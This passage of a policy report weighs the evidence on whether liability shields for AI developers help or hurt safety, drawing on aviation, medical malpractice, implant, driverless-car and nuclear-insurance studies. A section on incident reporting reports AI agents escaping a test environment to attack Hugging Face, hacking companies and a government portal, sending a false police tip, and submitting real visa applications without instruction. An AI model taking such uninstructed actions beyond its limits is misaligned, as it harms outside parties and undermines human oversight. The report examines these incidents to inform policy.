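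Helland and Tabarrok drew 20,000 aircraft from the federal registry for 1982 to 2003 and matched them to accident records. They compared planes over and under 18 years old before and after the 1994 law, controlling for each plane's model, age and year of manufacture. Losing the right to sue was associated with a drop in accidents of about 11 percent, from roughly 74 to 66 a year per 10,000 aircraft. Planes that turned 18 after 1994 showed nearly the same drop. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the test as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no drop. The version they published in 2012 puts the drop at 13.6 percent, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

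Owners also seem to have used their planes more cautiously. The share of aircraft in active use fell by about 5 percent, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds from a small base. But the survey behind these figures covered only two years after the law. To measure other precautions, Helland and Tabarrok studied crashes that investigators blamed on the weather alone, since the pilots in them should resemble pilots in general. After the law, the older planes in these crashes were more likely to have had a recent inspection, and their crews were more likely to have worn seat belts and filed a flight plan.

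The 11 percent drop in accidents is less impressive than it looks because only minor accidents fell. These made up just 12 percent of the total, so almost all of them would have had to disappear to produce that drop. Helland and Tabarrok themselves consider that effect too large. An owner who cannot sue may also have less reason to report a minor accident. Their estimate that the law would prevent about 58 deaths a year applies the 11 percent to fatal crashes, although their breakdown found no fall in serious ones. A direct comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes showed a 15 percent drop, but it was not statistically significant.

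Helland and Tabarrok caution that aviation is heavily regulated and that pilots have plenty of safety information. The manufacturers had also designed these planes when they expected to face lawsuits over them indefinitely, so the law's effects cannot show how carefully they would have designed a plane that nobody could sue them over.

### When the shield protects the person who causes the harm

No-fault car insurance protects careless drivers from some lawsuits. Each driver claims from his own insurer and can sue the other driver only if his injuries pass a threshold. Sixteen states had adopted such laws by 1975.

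Most states that adopted no-fault laws made insurance compulsory at the same time, which could also make drivers less careful. To separate the two effects, *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) compares no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but still allowed ordinary lawsuits. Using data from 1970 to 1998, it finds that no-fault raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent, which would mean 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year nationally. Deaths rose more where the threshold for suing was higher, as one would expect if lawsuits deterred bad driving.

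However, when Cohen and Dehejia looked only at a four-year window around each law's passage, the increase was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Other studies conflict. In 1982, Elisabeth Landes found more deaths under no-fault, but Paul Zador and Adrian Lund reran her analysis four years later with more data and found the opposite. *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (Loughran, 2001) found no increase in fatal accident rates between 1967 and 1989. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) did find higher rates between 1982 and 1994, after allowing for the possibility that states with unusual accident records were more likely to pass the laws.

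Any effect of no-fault on driving may be hard to detect because drivers can die in their own crashes, which gives them another strong reason to be careful. Surgeons do not share their patients' danger. Patients can also do much less than pilots to prevent an accident, so if a shield makes hospitals and doctors less careful, extra care by patients can do little to offset that.

In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) studied caps on noneconomic damages, the money courts award for losses such as pain and suffering. Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas introduced caps between 2003 and 2005. The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed an early version of the paper for Jotwell in 2015. She reported that it compared these states with 26 that had no new cap, and that preventable injuries to hospital patients rose by 10 to 15 percent after the caps. The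 published paper also finds an increase in certain non-fatal injuries.

The increase included mistakes that often lead to lawsuits, such as leaving an object inside a patient after surgery. According to Relias Media, a publisher for health professionals, it also included infections from intravenous lines, which seldom lead to lawsuits. Hospitals may therefore have relaxed their safety efforts in general, not just for the mistakes most likely to get them sued. The rise was gradual, and most of the extra mistakes were not serious enough to kill, so a study that counted deaths in the first year or two after a cap could easily have missed the increase.

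Zabinski and Black relied on hospital billing records, which omit many errors, and they acknowledge that some other change in the five states could explain their result. The size of the caps' effect is also surprising because, as Engstrom notes, only about 2 percent of negligently injured patients sue, and a doctor's insurance premium usually doesn't depend on her own claims record.

Frakes and Jena, however, used national hospital discharge records and found no decline in the quality of care after damages caps. In 2020, Michelle Mello, the Stanford professor who commented on Doctronic, and her colleagues reviewed 37 studies of malpractice risk and the quality of care, most of which found no association. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022) replies that researchers studying rare events may have to combine many patients and outcomes to detect deterrence. The evidence from medicine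 thus gives some support to the fear that shields weaken care, but much of that support comes from a few states' experience in the 2000s.

### When lawsuits keep safer products off the market

A shield can also reduce accidents by making safer products cheaper or easier to buy. Annual sales of new small aircraft in the United States fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, while owners kept flying their old ones. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, blame liability costs, which rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. They estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. High prices also led some pilots to buy home-built planes, which crash more often.

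This estimate is much larger than Helland and Tabarrok's, but it depends on how much of the slump in sales was due to lawsuits. The U.S. General Accounting Office's *General Aviation* (2001) also attributes the slump to other costs and changes in lifestyle. Still, Cessna, which had stopped building small aircraft because of liability, resumed soon after the 1994 law. Kalra and Groves feared that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would cause the same kind of harm, a long delay in replacing dangerous equipment.

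Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, looked for similar benefits across the whole economy. In the United States, "tort reform" usually means laws that limit lawsuits or damages. They expected these laws to lower the price of medicines and safety equipment, attract doctors, and encourage potential victims to be more careful. They compared accidental deaths, excluding those on the roads, in states with and without eight kinds of reform from 1981 to 2000. They found that the reforms were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths overall.

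The table gives their estimates for the six reforms with a statistically significant effect. The last column shows the results when they allowed each state to follow its own long-term trend in accidental deaths.

| Reform | Estimated deaths, 1981–2000 | Change in death rate | Change after allowing for state trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on noneconomic damages | 5,242 fewer | −3.5% | −2.2% |
| Stricter proof for punitive damages | 11,798 fewer | −2.6% | +0.9%, not significant |
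| Limits on product liability | 16,841 fewer | −3.8% | +0.1%, not significant |
| Limits on interest owed before judgment | 9,060 fewer | −4.9% | −1.7%, not significant |
| Subtracting a victim's insurance payments from damages | 14,160 more | +4.7% | +3.6% |
| Telling juries about a victim's insurance payments | 4,468 more | +2.4% | −1.2%, not significant |

Product liability reform, the closest of these to a shield for AI developers, saves the most lives in the main estimate, but that benefit disappears once state trends are included. A likely explanation is that deaths were already falling faster in the states that passed the reform. Rubin and Shepherd describe their results as robust, but including state trends removes most of the reduction in deaths. The total also seems sensitive to method, since Liability Risk and Insurance's *State tort reform measures mean fewer deaths* attributes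 a figure of 14,222 to Rubin for the same years.

One reform still appeared harmful after the test. It lets courts subtract the victim's own insurance payments from the damages, so a careless defendant may owe nothing. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that this is why deaths rose after it and fell after milder reforms.

Rubin and Shepherd (2006) obtained a different result for road deaths. In *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths*, they associated the reforms of 1980 to 2000 with about 7,500 additional deaths. Limits on product liability were associated with fewer road deaths, while stricter proof for punitive damages was associated with more. Drivers often injure strangers, who get nothing in return for losing the right to sue, whereas a patient might get a cheaper medicine.

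Some limits on liability may even make defendants more careful. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible, so a company with few assets may leave a richer one to pay. Many states have changed this rule so that each defendant pays something closer to its own share. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2012) found that accidental deaths fell after these changes, which fits the idea that more defendants then had a reason to take care. But in 2006 Rubin and Shepherd found more road deaths after the same reform, and in 2007 they found no significant benefit from it. This matters for AI because Utah's draft bill on medical AI would impose joint and several liability on developers.

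### When the shield protects a distant supplier

Innovation can suffer when a company is sued over a product to which it contributed only a small part. In the 1980s, Vitek made jaw implants coated with Teflon that it bought from the chemical company DuPont. Many implants broke down inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, which had sold only a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won nearly all of the cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from the sales. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

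*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after these lawsuits. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. Patents for the polymers themselves did not change significantly, because suppliers had many other customers. The lawsuits hurt implant makers, who could not easily replace the materials.

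In 1998, Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most of these suits, provided they had neither made nor sold the implant and their material met the agreed specifications. Patients could still sue the implant's manufacturer, which had chosen the material and designed the device. Galasso and Luo's patent count cannot be used to tell whether the missing implants would have been safe. Inventors who switched from implants to other devices would also have made the gap look larger.

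Liability can increase research as well as reduce it. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers facing different liability costs. At the average cost, liability raised spending on research and development, as a share of sales, by about 15 percent. Companies have reason to design safer products when unsafe ones are expensive. But at very high liability costs, research fell, presumably because companies gave up on some products. DuPont's position was similarly extreme, since it faced enormous claims and earned hardly any revenue from implants. Because Viscusi and Moore compared different companies rather than studying a change in the law, other differences between industries could explain part of their result.

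Shielding a product's users from liability can also reduce demand for safer versions of it. In an earlier paper, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited doctors' liability. The effect was strongest in the fields where patients sue most often. Doctors who worry less about malpractice claims may be less willing to pay for equipment that prevents mistakes. If hospitals were immune from liability for errors they made with AI, they might similarly spend less on tools that catch those errors.

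### Which cases resemble AI

Small-aircraft owners could respond to the 1994 law by inspecting a plane, grounding it or flying only by day. Most people who use AI have no equivalent precautions against a hidden fault. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, point out that even sophisticated users may struggle to judge AI-written legal advice. Courts have penalised people without lawyers for submitting false AI-written arguments, even though these litigants lacked the expertise to notice the errors. Making such users bear the loss gives them a reason to be careful but doesn't help them find the errors. A pedestrian in front of a driverless car can do even less about its software, so immunity for the developer would resemble the hospital case more than the aircraft one.

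Businesses that deploy AI have more control, since they can limit what an agent may buy or delete. Shielding the developer from liability might make these businesses more careful about setting such limits. The shield would improve safety only if that gain outweighed any loss of care by the developer. No study has measured either effect for AI.

The timing of a shield also matters. A close AI counterpart to the aircraft law would protect a developer that published a model's weights years ago and can no longer repair the copies other people now run and modify. The Future of Life Institute's model law, which ends strict liability for published weights after five years, is somewhat similar. But when customers use a model over the internet, its developer can correct a fault at any time, so immunity from the day of release would cover the period when the developer has the most safety decisions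 to make.

Rubin and Shepherd's argument about prices works best when the people at risk are also the customers. If immunity made an AI diagnostic tool cheaper, patients might accept a slightly higher risk of error for a test they could not otherwise afford. But a cyclist hit by a driverless taxi does not benefit from lower fares. Cyclists might still benefit if immunity helped driverless taxis replace dangerous human drivers sooner, as new aircraft would have replaced old ones, but only if lawsuits were the main thing delaying the taxis.

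Other pressures can keep a shielded company careful, as they did in the older industries. Federal officials certify aircraft designs, and pilots have their own lives at stake. Doctors answer to licensing boards and professional ethics, yet Zabinski and Black still found more mistakes after damages caps, so these pressures may not be enough. A chatbot developer usually has no licence to lose and is in no physical danger from its product. It does have a reputation to protect, but customers can respond only to the faults they hear about.

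Insurers are an unreliable substitute for lawsuits because companies buy liability insurance to protect themselves from lawsuits. Amir and colleagues propose insurance for AI legal services with premiums that depend on performance, so a service that gave worse advice would pay more. A developer with complete immunity would have no liability to insure, so it would not have this financial incentive to perform better. A damages cap would preserve some of the incentive, as would a law that required insurance and let injured users claim on it directly.

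The implant case is the strongest support for a shield, but only for companies in DuPont's position. Chip makers and volunteer authors of free software libraries are in a similar position, because they supply thousands of products they did not design and could not test. Lawsuits over one of those products might lead them to stop supplying a whole field. The developer of a large general-purpose model has much more influence over what goes wrong, because it trains the model's behaviour, can test it for dangerous uses, and can often correct a fault for every customer at once.

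Even so, the same AI developer can be a distant supplier in one case and the effective manufacturer in another. Suppose a start-up builds a tool for reading X-rays on top of a general-purpose model. If the start-up mislabels the images it uses to adapt the model, the model's developer had no more control over the mistake than DuPont had over the jaw implant. But if the model produces made-up test results in every product built on it, its developer is the company best able to prevent them. A narrow shield could protect the developer only in the first case, as Michigan protects carmakers from claims over other companies' modifications. Under the RISE Act, a developer that met the disclosure rules and was not reckless could be immune in both cases.

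## Whether deployment produces safety knowledge that others can use

A liability shield that brings more AI systems into use could offset some of its harm to safety if people learn from those systems how to make AI safer. For that to happen, companies would have to learn from operating a system how safe it is and what goes wrong, and people outside the company would have to find out too. Driverless cars offer the best evidence on both points, because their developers have counted miles and crashes for years.

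### How many miles prove a car safe

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far a fleet must drive to prove that it is less deadly than human drivers. American traffic was then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Suppose a fleet has exactly that death rate, *r* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). Once that chance has fallen to 5 percent, a fleet that still has no deaths probably has a lower rate than human drivers, and statisticians call this 95 percent confidence. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives

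*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles. A single death along the way would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below the human rate. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of events, so estimating the rate to within 20 percent takes (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96, events. The table applies both calculations to deaths, injuries and crashes, using the human rates in *Driving to Safety*.

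| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one that would show a lower rate | Miles needed to measure a rate that high to within 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Measuring the death rate precisely would therefore take about 96 deaths, and a safer fleet would take even longer to reach that number. Injuries and minor crashes provide information much sooner. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot prove their cars safe before release by test driving alone, and that regulators need other methods, as well as rules they can adapt as evidence arrives.

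The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. Developers update their software often, and an update that corrects one fault can introduce another. The more a company changes its system in response to what it learns, the less its old miles can be used to judge the current system.

### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo has driven almost as far as the first calculation requires, which is ample mileage for a conclusion about injuries. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

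That distance is too short to support a conclusion about deaths. At the rate in *Driving to Safety*, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo's cars have also been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but human death rates also include crashes involving blameless drivers.

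Waymo counts every crash that involves one of its cars, whoever caused it. To calculate the crash rate for human drivers, its researchers use police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same cities. They try to limit the comparison to passenger vehicles on similar roads, and adjust it for the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most.

Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo's published studies raise the human injury-crash rate, using a federal estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be 68 percent as high, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to about 74 percent, which is still large.

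Critics also object that the average human driver is a weak benchmark, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) addressed part of this objection in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to two injury claims, while Swiss Re would have expected 26 from human drivers. The advantage was almost as large against recent car models. Waymo also helped write this study, but insurers have their own reasons to count claims correctly. If injured people could not sue, there would be few liability claims to count, and this check on Waymo's figures would disappear.

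Philip Koopman and William Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a low average crash rate is not enough if a car drives negligently in particular situations or shifts risk onto vulnerable people. Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses is an example.

Waymo's figures give little sign that its cars became safer as they drove more. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2024) found that the cars had 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A later study by Waymo's researchers, at 56.7 million miles, also found a reduction of about 80 percent. The latest figure is 82 percent, after nearly 40 times the mileage of the first study. If Waymo had improved as fast as the hypothetical fleet described earlier, the reduction would now be about 93 percent.

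Waymo may still have learned a great deal. It moved into new cities while the studies were under way, so better software may have offset harder driving. Many of the remaining crashes happen when another driver hits a Waymo car, and software can prevent only some of those. Waymo may also have done most of its learning with safety drivers, before the driverless miles these studies cover. Outsiders could tell these explanations apart if the company published crash rates for each version of its software on the same streets.

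### What rivals and regulators get to see

Rivals can learn from a fault that Waymo finds and fixes only if they hear about it, and the main public records contain little of what their engineers would need.

Outsiders can see from California's annual disengagement reports how often a human took over during testing, and roughly why. But a company testing on empty suburban roads will report fewer disengagements than one testing in central San Francisco, even if its software is worse. The reports cover only cars under testing permits, so they stop when a company begins commercial driverless service, which is when supporters of early deployment expect the most learning.

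NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order applies nationwide and includes commercial services. It is the order under which Cruise filed the reports that left out the dragging. NHTSA loosened the order in 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes and exempting minor driverless crashes that cause less than $1,000 in damage. Companies also no longer have to report a crash involving a driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, just because a vehicle was towed.

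The order does not require companies to report how many miles they drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it alone. Companies can also ask the agency to withhold the description of a crash as confidential business information. Tesla did this in 2025 for its robotaxi crashes in Austin, while Waymo made its descriptions public. A rival reading Tesla's entries could learn that a car had hit something, but not what software error had caused the crash.

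| Record | What outsiders can learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| California's disengagement reports | How often, and roughly why, a human took over during testing | How dangerous each situation was, and anything about commercial driverless service |
| Federal crash reports | When and where crashes happened, sometimes with a description | Miles driven, near misses and the results of any correction |
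| Companies' own data | Whatever the company chooses to publish | Usually near misses, internal fault analyses and failed corrections |

Companies keep the most useful records private. Waymo has released a large collection of camera and laser recordings since 2019, which researchers use to train and test driving software. But a rival can't learn from recordings of ordinary traffic which of Waymo's designs failed or how its engineers corrected them. A company has little reason to publish that information, since it cost money to acquire and could help competitors and plaintiffs.

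Official investigations and lawsuits make some safety knowledge public even when companies don't share it. Any developer could learn from the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash that Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. The lawsuit against Tesla in Miami brought out crash data that the company had said it could not find. Complete immunity would stop lawsuits from producing such information. Since extra deployment mainly teaches the company that deploys, a government that grants a liability shield for the sake of learning would then have to require the company to share what it finds.

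### Immunity for pilots who report their mistakes

Reporting immunity is the liability shield most directly intended to promote shared learning, and its best-known example comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

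The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a programme for reporting such incidents, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the work to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake sends NASA a report. Analysts read it, call the sender if they need more detail, and remove anything that could identify the people involved. They return the part of the form with the sender's name, stamped with the date, and keep no copy. The FAA cannot use the report to punish the sender. If the FAA discovers the violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she can prove she filed on time.

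The protection applies only if the violation was unintentional, the pilot files a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it, and the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years. It does not cover accidents, crimes or conduct that shows a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

NASA has received more than two million reports. It sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can correct them, publishes a monthly safety newsletter, and keeps a public database that airlines and researchers can search. If a confusing chart misleads pilots from four airlines, an analyst can spot the pattern even if each airline has seen only one case. But researchers cannot use the database to measure how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary and the promise of immunity affects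 who files. It is also hard to say how many crashes the system has prevented, since flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades.

The immunity does not affect an injured passenger's legal claims. It removes only the FAA's penalties, covers individuals but not airlines, and excludes accidents. It is therefore a much smaller concession than a shield against lawsuits.

### Do companies that confess behave better?

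Companies might use reporting immunity differently from pilots, by confessing to small violations to win a regulator's trust while hiding large ones. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short tested this in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) by studying the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for companies that find, promptly report and correct their own violations.

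Toffel and Short found that regulators inspected these companies less often after they reported their own violations, treating the reports as a sign that the companies were policing themselves. On average, the companies that reported themselves did go on to comply better with the law and improve their environmental performance. But they had chosen to report, so something else, such as a change of management, could have caused both the reporting and the improvement.

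*Coerced Confessions*, an earlier paper by Short and Toffel (2008), examined what led companies to report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to report a violation if they had immunity for doing so or if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Both immunity and the fear of being caught therefore seem to encourage reporting.

An invented example shows why the two work together. A company discovers a fault that has already hurt people. If it reports the fault, it expects to pay a $2 million fine and $3 million in damages, for a total of $5 million. If it hides the fault and someone finds out, the fine rises to $5 million and the total to $8 million. Hiding is therefore cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 62.5 percent. Waiving the $2 million fine for companies that report lowers that threshold to 37.5 percent.

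If the chance of discovery is only 20 percent, waiving the fine does not change the company's decision, because the lawsuits alone make reporting too expensive. The government could also shield the company from lawsuits, but then the injured people would not be compensated. It could instead make discovery more likely through inspections or whistleblower protection. Waiving the fine is enough for faults that have not yet hurt anyone, because there are no damages to pay.

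### Relief for victims of AI cyberattacks

The White House's SI Force proposed a version of reporting immunity in November 2026. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the task force urged federal agencies to enforce their rules more flexibly, for 12 months or longer, when a company voluntarily and honestly discloses a security weakness or incident. The task force argued that advances in AI may have made existing security standards outdated. A hospital that followed last year's rules, for instance, might still be unable to keep out an AI agent, and might say nothing for fear of a penalty.

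Accounts differ on which companies the task force meant. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) reported that the task force wanted agencies to be lenient with AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the website of the software vendor Emergent, likewise describes the relief as an incentive for AI companies to disclose incidents.

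The legal relief under discussion appears to be for companies that suffer attacks. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (Reuters, 2026), the most direct account, relies on an administration statement that treats AI developers and critical infrastructure providers separately. The task force discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and ways to let infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, disclose vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Newsroom America's summary also describes the relief as being for companies "affected by" AI-driven attacks. An AI developer could perhaps qualify if someone hacked it, but neither account mentions relief for a developer whose own agent hacked someone else.

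*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

A White House memo dated December 7 took the proposal further. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, reports that agencies are to spend the next year encouraging companies to report incidents they have no legal duty to disclose, and to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. Companies must still fix the weaknesses they report. *White House sends urgent message to private sector* (The News International, 2026) reports that the memo focuses on sectors such as power, water, health and transport. In November, the 12 months were the minimum period of relief, but here they seem to be the time agencies have to act. A company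 that reports an attack next month may therefore not yet know what protection it has.

The memo cannot cancel a patient's claim under state law against a hospital that lost her records. Congress has gone somewhat further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability for sharing information about threats, but not for careless security that let an attacker in. Lee, Sattineni and Healey (2026), in *SIPA Cyber Regulations Watch*, report that the Act's temporary extension ends on December 11, 2026, and that 35 industry organisations want Congress to renew it until 2035. If the Act lapses, companies will have less protection for sharing information just as the White House asks them to share more.

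### When AI agents cause the incident

Developers of AI agents have no comparable immunity and few clear duties to report incidents. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's frontier AI law, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

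The threshold for reporting an incident matters more than the deadline. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, but they use essentially the same definition of an incident. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition, and that no federal law clearly requires a report.

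OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack. GovAI also points out that the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. OpenAI published a technical report and let outsiders investigate. GovAI found that voluntary investigations of this kind had produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited.

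Companies have often been slow to disclose incidents. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later said that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. If waiting for that investigation was the main reason for the delay, a firm deadline would have shortened it more than immunity.

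Immunity cannot get a company to report an incident it has not noticed. In July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the tip. Better monitoring would have shortened the delay, but immunity that reduced a company's liability for harm could weaken its incentive to pay for monitoring.

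Federal agencies have begun to build a voluntary system. In October, three of them published guidance that defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. The definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected. Hoefer gives the example of another Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The guidance also covers near misses, and the agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and analyse the causes before restarting a system.

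Hoefer points out that a more candid report is more useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor, because it may record what engineers knew and when. GovAI recommends pilot safe harbors that encourage early and honest reports, to support mandatory reporting. Developers would still have to report near misses, including those during training and internal use, and to preserve specified data. The plan also calls for independent investigation of serious cases, and for checks that developers carry out their repairs and that other developers learn the lessons.

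Aviation's reporting system would need changes to work for AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies train frontier models, and a description of an unusual failure might identify the developer even if unnamed. A test program for AI could not rely on anonymity, so it would need explicit limits on how agencies and courts may use a report. The rule that keeps NTSB reports out of damages trials offers a model.

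A safe harbor could also exclude incidents that have already harmed someone, as aviation does. OpenAI's agents had reportedly probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. If OpenAI had noticed and reported the probing at once, a waiver of penalties for that report would not have harmed Hugging Face, and the warning might have given it time to fix the weaknesses.

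## Who pays when a shielded developer causes harm

When a legislature bars an injured person from suing a developer, someone other than the developer has to bear the loss. Suppose an AI system that runs a factory's refrigeration releases ammonia because of a fault in its model, injuring a neighbour, and the model's developer is immune. The neighbour has $400,000 in medical bills and $250,000 in lost earnings, and a jury would value her pain at $350,000.

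She can still sue the factory, which deployed the system. If she proves the factory was careless, it may owe her the whole $1 million. If it took reasonable care, it will probably owe her nothing. In that case, her health insurer pays most of the medical bills and passes the cost on to its other customers. Health insurers can often recover such payments from whoever caused the injury, but the developer's immunity would normally block that claim too. The state may replace some of her earnings through disability benefits. Nobody compensates her for the pain, so she bears at least $350,000 of the loss, and far more if she has no insurance.

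Companies can also shift losses to customers by contract. Amir and colleagues report that many AI legal services disclaim liability in their terms of service and describe their products as "legal information" or self-help. Most customers get adequate advice, but the few who don't can be left to bear catastrophic losses themselves.

In two older industries, Congress limited lawsuits but also arranged for someone to pay the victims.

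### The nuclear industry's shared insurance

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. It capped what the industry could owe the public after an accident. As the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains, a reactor's owner accepts all the liability for damage to the public, and after a severe release of radiation it must give up most of its legal defences. The money comes from two layers of insurance:

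1. Each plant site carries $500 million of private liability insurance.
2. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5 percent surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million.

The cap is therefore $0.5 billion + 95 × $165.9 million, or about $16.3 billion per accident. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything above it, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Victims of a very large accident might also have to wait, because owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year. At that rate, collecting the full second layer would take more than six years.

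No American accident has yet exhausted the first layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced evacuated families money for living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers paid about $71 million in all, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

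A worse accident could exceed the cap. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

### What the cap is worth to reactor owners

Without the cap, owners would have to insure against larger accidents or risk bankruptcy. Three estimates of what the cap saves them differ enormously.

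| Estimate | Method | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, 1990 | Extrapolates from the premiums owners pay for cover below the cap | Up to $33 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 1998 | Same method, after correcting an error | About a tenth as much |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | Uses engineers' estimates of accident risks and damage | About $600,000 |

Anthony Heyes later disowned his own figure. He explained in the magazine Regulation (2002) that both academic estimates assume insurers know the true chance of a disaster and set premiums accordingly. He thought nobody knew that chance, and the values he considered plausible spanned a sixtyfold range.

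The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* avoids that assumption but relies on engineers being right about extremely rare events. It describes an accident that would cost $500 billion and happen about three times in 100 million years, which adds $15,000 a year to the expected cost. Other accidents presumably account for most of the $600,000. Even if the total were ten times too low, full insurance would raise the cost of new nuclear power by only about 1 percent.

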